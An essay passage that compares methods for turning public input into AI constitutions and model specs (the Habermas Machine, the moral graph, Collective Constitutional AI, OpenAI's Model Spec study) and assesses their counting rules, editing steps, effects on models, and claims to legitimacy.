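DeepMind's researchers compared counting rules more directly in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), which describes a system they built before the Habermas Machine. The rules ranged from "utilitarian" to "Rawlsian". A utilitarian rule picks the statement with the highest total approval, while a Rawlsian rule picks the one whose lowest rating is highest. If five people rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 out of 7, and another 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, the utilitarian rule picks the first, with 29 points against 24. The Rawlsian rule picks the second, because its lowest rating is 4 rather than 1.

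The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, which makes it harder for people to gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. One model writes candidate statements from the participants' written opinions. Another predicts how each participant would rank the statements, and a ranked-choice vote using those predictions picks the winner. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that this simulated election contributed most to participants' approval of the result.

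The moral graph is a clearer test of how the counting method affects which values win. It scores values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A value's score rises more when people judge it wiser than a high-scoring value than when they judge it wiser than a low-scoring one. Suppose ten people say value B is wiser than A, and six say value C is wiser than B. A simple count puts B first, but PageRank puts C first because part of B's score passes to C. With the usual settings, and treating each comparison as one link, the scores of A, B and C are in the ratio 1 : 1.85 : 2.57.

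In the abortion case, Klingefjord and colleagues tracked "Informed Autonomy", the value that people who had had or considered an abortion expressed most often. As more participants voted, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a simple count. The researchers see this as evidence that their method finds expertise without anyone having to name the experts. The result also shows that two reasonable ways of counting the same judgements can rank values differently.

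### Editing the answers into rules

After the Polis vote, three people merged similar statements, settling disagreements by consensus. The team then reworded each one as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging gave each idea one place in the constitution, however many people had suggested it, whereas Anthropic's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times. Merging or repeating an idea is a way of deciding how much weight it gets. The facilitator of the 2017 juries similarly affected the ranking of reasons by combining them.

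OpenAI automated much of the editing. It built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model instructed to apply the Spec to the same four replies that participants had ranked. People agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI was comparing replies two at a time, as its discussion of pairwise preferences suggests, guessing would have produced 50 per cent agreement. OpenAI points out that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the rules in the Spec.

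The researchers looked for changes to the Spec where the ranker and the participants disagreed most. In one approach, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. OpenAI tried two versions of the automated approach, one reading large batches of conversations and the other a single conversation at a time, and their proposals overlapped substantially. This is some evidence that the result did not depend on one way of reading the data, although a different underlying model could still have changed it. The researcher also found that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach missed.

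OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that participants had not considered, such as mass manipulation. They adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. Participants never saw the final wording, whereas the British jurors checked their reports before publication.

In the Habermas Machine experiments, each participant read a first draft of the group's statement and wrote a private critique, and the system used the critiques to revise the draft. The minority side made up 29 per cent of participants on average. The weight of its views rose from 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size, to 0.36 in the revised ones. In a separate experiment, participants preferred revisions that took account of their critiques to revisions that the system wrote without seeing the critiques.

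The same researchers compared the system's statements with those of non-professional human mediators, whom they had trained and offered a bonus. Participants preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time. Discussion through the system also brought opinions within groups closer, by about eight percentage points on a measure of how far one side outnumbered the other. Just reading each other's opinions had no such effect.

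That convergence could mean that the editor steered the group. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups tended to move in the direction the system's statements leaned, and found no significant relationship. In a virtual assembly of 200 people, opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. But every group answered the same nine questions and none heard expert witnesses, so the experiment cannot show how different wording or evidence would have changed the shifts.

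### The effect on the model

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's principles and the other Anthropic's. This comparison is much better controlled than any between two juries.

The models performed almost equally well on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, age and race. The models also handled some controversial questions differently. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. Human raters saw little difference in helpfulness. The difference in their harm ratings was barely statistically significant, equivalent to one model winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. It is unclear which model did better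 on harm because the paper labels the scale inconsistently.

Public input also made the model's answers slightly less like the public's. On a test that compares a model's answers with American opinion surveys, the public model scored two to three percentage points lower for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which need not share their politics.

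The comparison shows that the new constitution changed the model, but not how much of the change came from the public's values and how much from the editors' choices. The public constitution contained different ideas, but it also had less repetition and more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid. Either of these differences in style could have affected the model's tone. Researchers could separate the effects of ideas and editing by training another model on Anthropic's ideas, edited in the same style as the public's.

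The tests also did not check whether the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow particular principles. The other projects provide less evidence about models. OpenAI measured agreement with a document, and the moral graph project had not yet reported results from a model trained on the graph.

### How much power the public has

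Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) say in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic used one clause from the public constitution to train a model it released. They propose a scale for grading how much power a developer, government or other authority has handed to a public process.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the authority, which sets the question and interprets the answer |
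| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition is met |
| 5 | Also decides when and how public processes are used |

Collective Constitutional AI is at level 1 because it informed Anthropic's decisions. OpenAI's 2025 study is also at level 1, since the company chose the prompts and its reviewers decided which changes to accept.

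Ovadya and colleagues don't assume that a higher level is always better. They also grade the quality of a process, including whether participants are representative and informed, whether they deliberate, and whether outsiders can follow what happened. Binding a developer to the result of a poor process could be worse than treating that result as advice. The repeat juries suggest that a process should also be required to give a similar answer when it is run again. If the verdict of a single group of 18 is binding, a company could be committed to a result that depends on who happened to be recruited.

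The scale also shows that an authority can keep control over framing even when public decisions are binding. At level 3, a decision is binding only within its remit, which is the scale's term for the charge. A company could therefore honour every public decision and still keep the important questions off the agenda. The public system controls how the processes work only at level 5.

### Does public input make the rules legitimate?

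Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue for public deliberation in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They believe that humanity should choose its own future, and that a very powerful AI will push the world towards whatever future it aims for, so humanity loses that choice if anyone else sets the aim. They conclude that the most powerful systems should follow "the will of humanity", meaning the considered preferences of every person. They accept that turning billions of preferences into one decision requires a rule for combining them, but they do not say which rule is right, which leaves a good deal undecided, as the moral graph shows.

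Huang and colleagues take a more modest argument from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, that people who disagree about values may still accept rules that come from a fair process. The moral graph study offers some support, since 89 per cent of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position, including people whose value others had judged less wise. The researchers also ran a version of Anthropic's Polis exercise with a new sample, and people rated it lower than the moral graph process on every relevant legitimacy question. This second Polis exercise could also have served as a repeat jury if the researchers had compared its winning statements with the originals.

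However, people can feel that a process is fair for reasons largely unrelated to how it reached its result. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 181 people learned of decisions on pay and hiring that went against their own preferences. Those who could explore other participants' experiences, including recordings of their voices, saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more. Such a display could help the losing side accept a fair result, but a company could also use it to make a badly framed process feel fair.

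Critics object that public input merely moves the power to frame an issue to whoever runs the process. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critics' arguments. Palomo Hernández argues that a system's goal, training data and counting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe objects to aiming for consensus at all, because Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher DeepMind named its system after, did not think deliberation should aim for it. Tessler and colleagues replied to a similar concern in 2024 by pointing out that a group statement can describe a disagreement as well as a shared view.

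DeepMind's researchers have since accepted much of the point about design. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) identify three places where unfairness can enter the Habermas Machine. The candidate statements may leave out a viewpoint, and the original system ensured variety only by avoiding exact duplicates. The predicted rankings may be less accurate for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English. The counting rule may favour the majority or the minority. They also warn that in very large groups, a system that seeks approval may produce bland statements.

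One proposal is to divide 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, find common ground in each, and then combine the results in stages, so that people can check the statements at every level. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying take up so much of participants' time. That would make it even more important to predict people's views accurately, and people would have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

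The critics are right that organisers made major framing decisions in every project here. But a developer that consults nobody makes the same decisions, usually with less scrutiny. Public input is an improvement if it makes those decisions visible and lets others challenge them. Huang and colleagues published their voting data and the code for creating the constitution, so anyone can apply a different cut-off and see which principles would still be included. OpenAI also released its participants' responses. Outsiders can recount these votes, but they would have to ask people again to learn how different seed statements or prompts would have changed the results. Until someone does, calling a constitution "public" gives it more authority than the evidence fully supports.

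### Broad principles and hard cases

Another criticism of Collective Constitutional AI, from Klingefjord and colleagues, is that its principles are too vague to guide a model. One reads, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." Hardly anyone could object to that, but it is little help in settling a dispute. Principles can also conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts.

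The juries on health data support this complaint, since they agreed more reliably on principles than on conditions or on who should be in charge. The two Manchester juries of 2016, for example, both used the test of public benefit but disagreed about the local authority planners. The principle was stable partly because it left that decision open. A chatbot has to make such decisions in ordinary conversations, so two public constitutions could match almost word for word and still give little guidance on how a model should handle a divisive request.

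Vague principles can still be useful. The juries also agreed on many specific cases where opinion was lopsided, such as refusing data to a chain of health clubs. Similarly, OpenAI found that participants and its ranker largely agreed on honesty and fairness, and differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. *C3AI* cites research by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles were enough to make a model relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. A broad constitution may therefore work well for most requests and fail mainly on the divisive ones, where people most want to know whose values the model is following.

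The moral graph is meant to solve this by attaching each value to a situation. If the pattern in the juries holds, people should agree less on more specific rules, but the graph contained very few conflicts. Participants' judgements formed only one small loop of the kind where A is wiser than B, B than C, and C than A. This might be because people agree more than their slogans suggest, because the stories were persuasive, or because the researchers left out conflicts they could not resolve, which they did about 4 per cent of the time.

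The values may also be less specific than they look. Participants who were shown cards written for their own prompt alongside cards written for the other two chose both kinds equally often, about 38 per cent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. But if a card about advising a girl on abortion suits a question about homework just as well, it probably contains little that is particular to either.

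Someone still has to decide what a principle means in a hard case. In Collective Constitutional AI the model decided, and at OpenAI the company's reviewers did. Both projects asked people how a chatbot should behave, but not who should decide when its rules conflict. The 2021 juries disagreed about who should control pandemic data schemes, but cast few votes for leaving control with whoever was already responsible. If people feel the same way about AI companies, they may accept nearly every line of a constitution and still object to the company interpreting it.
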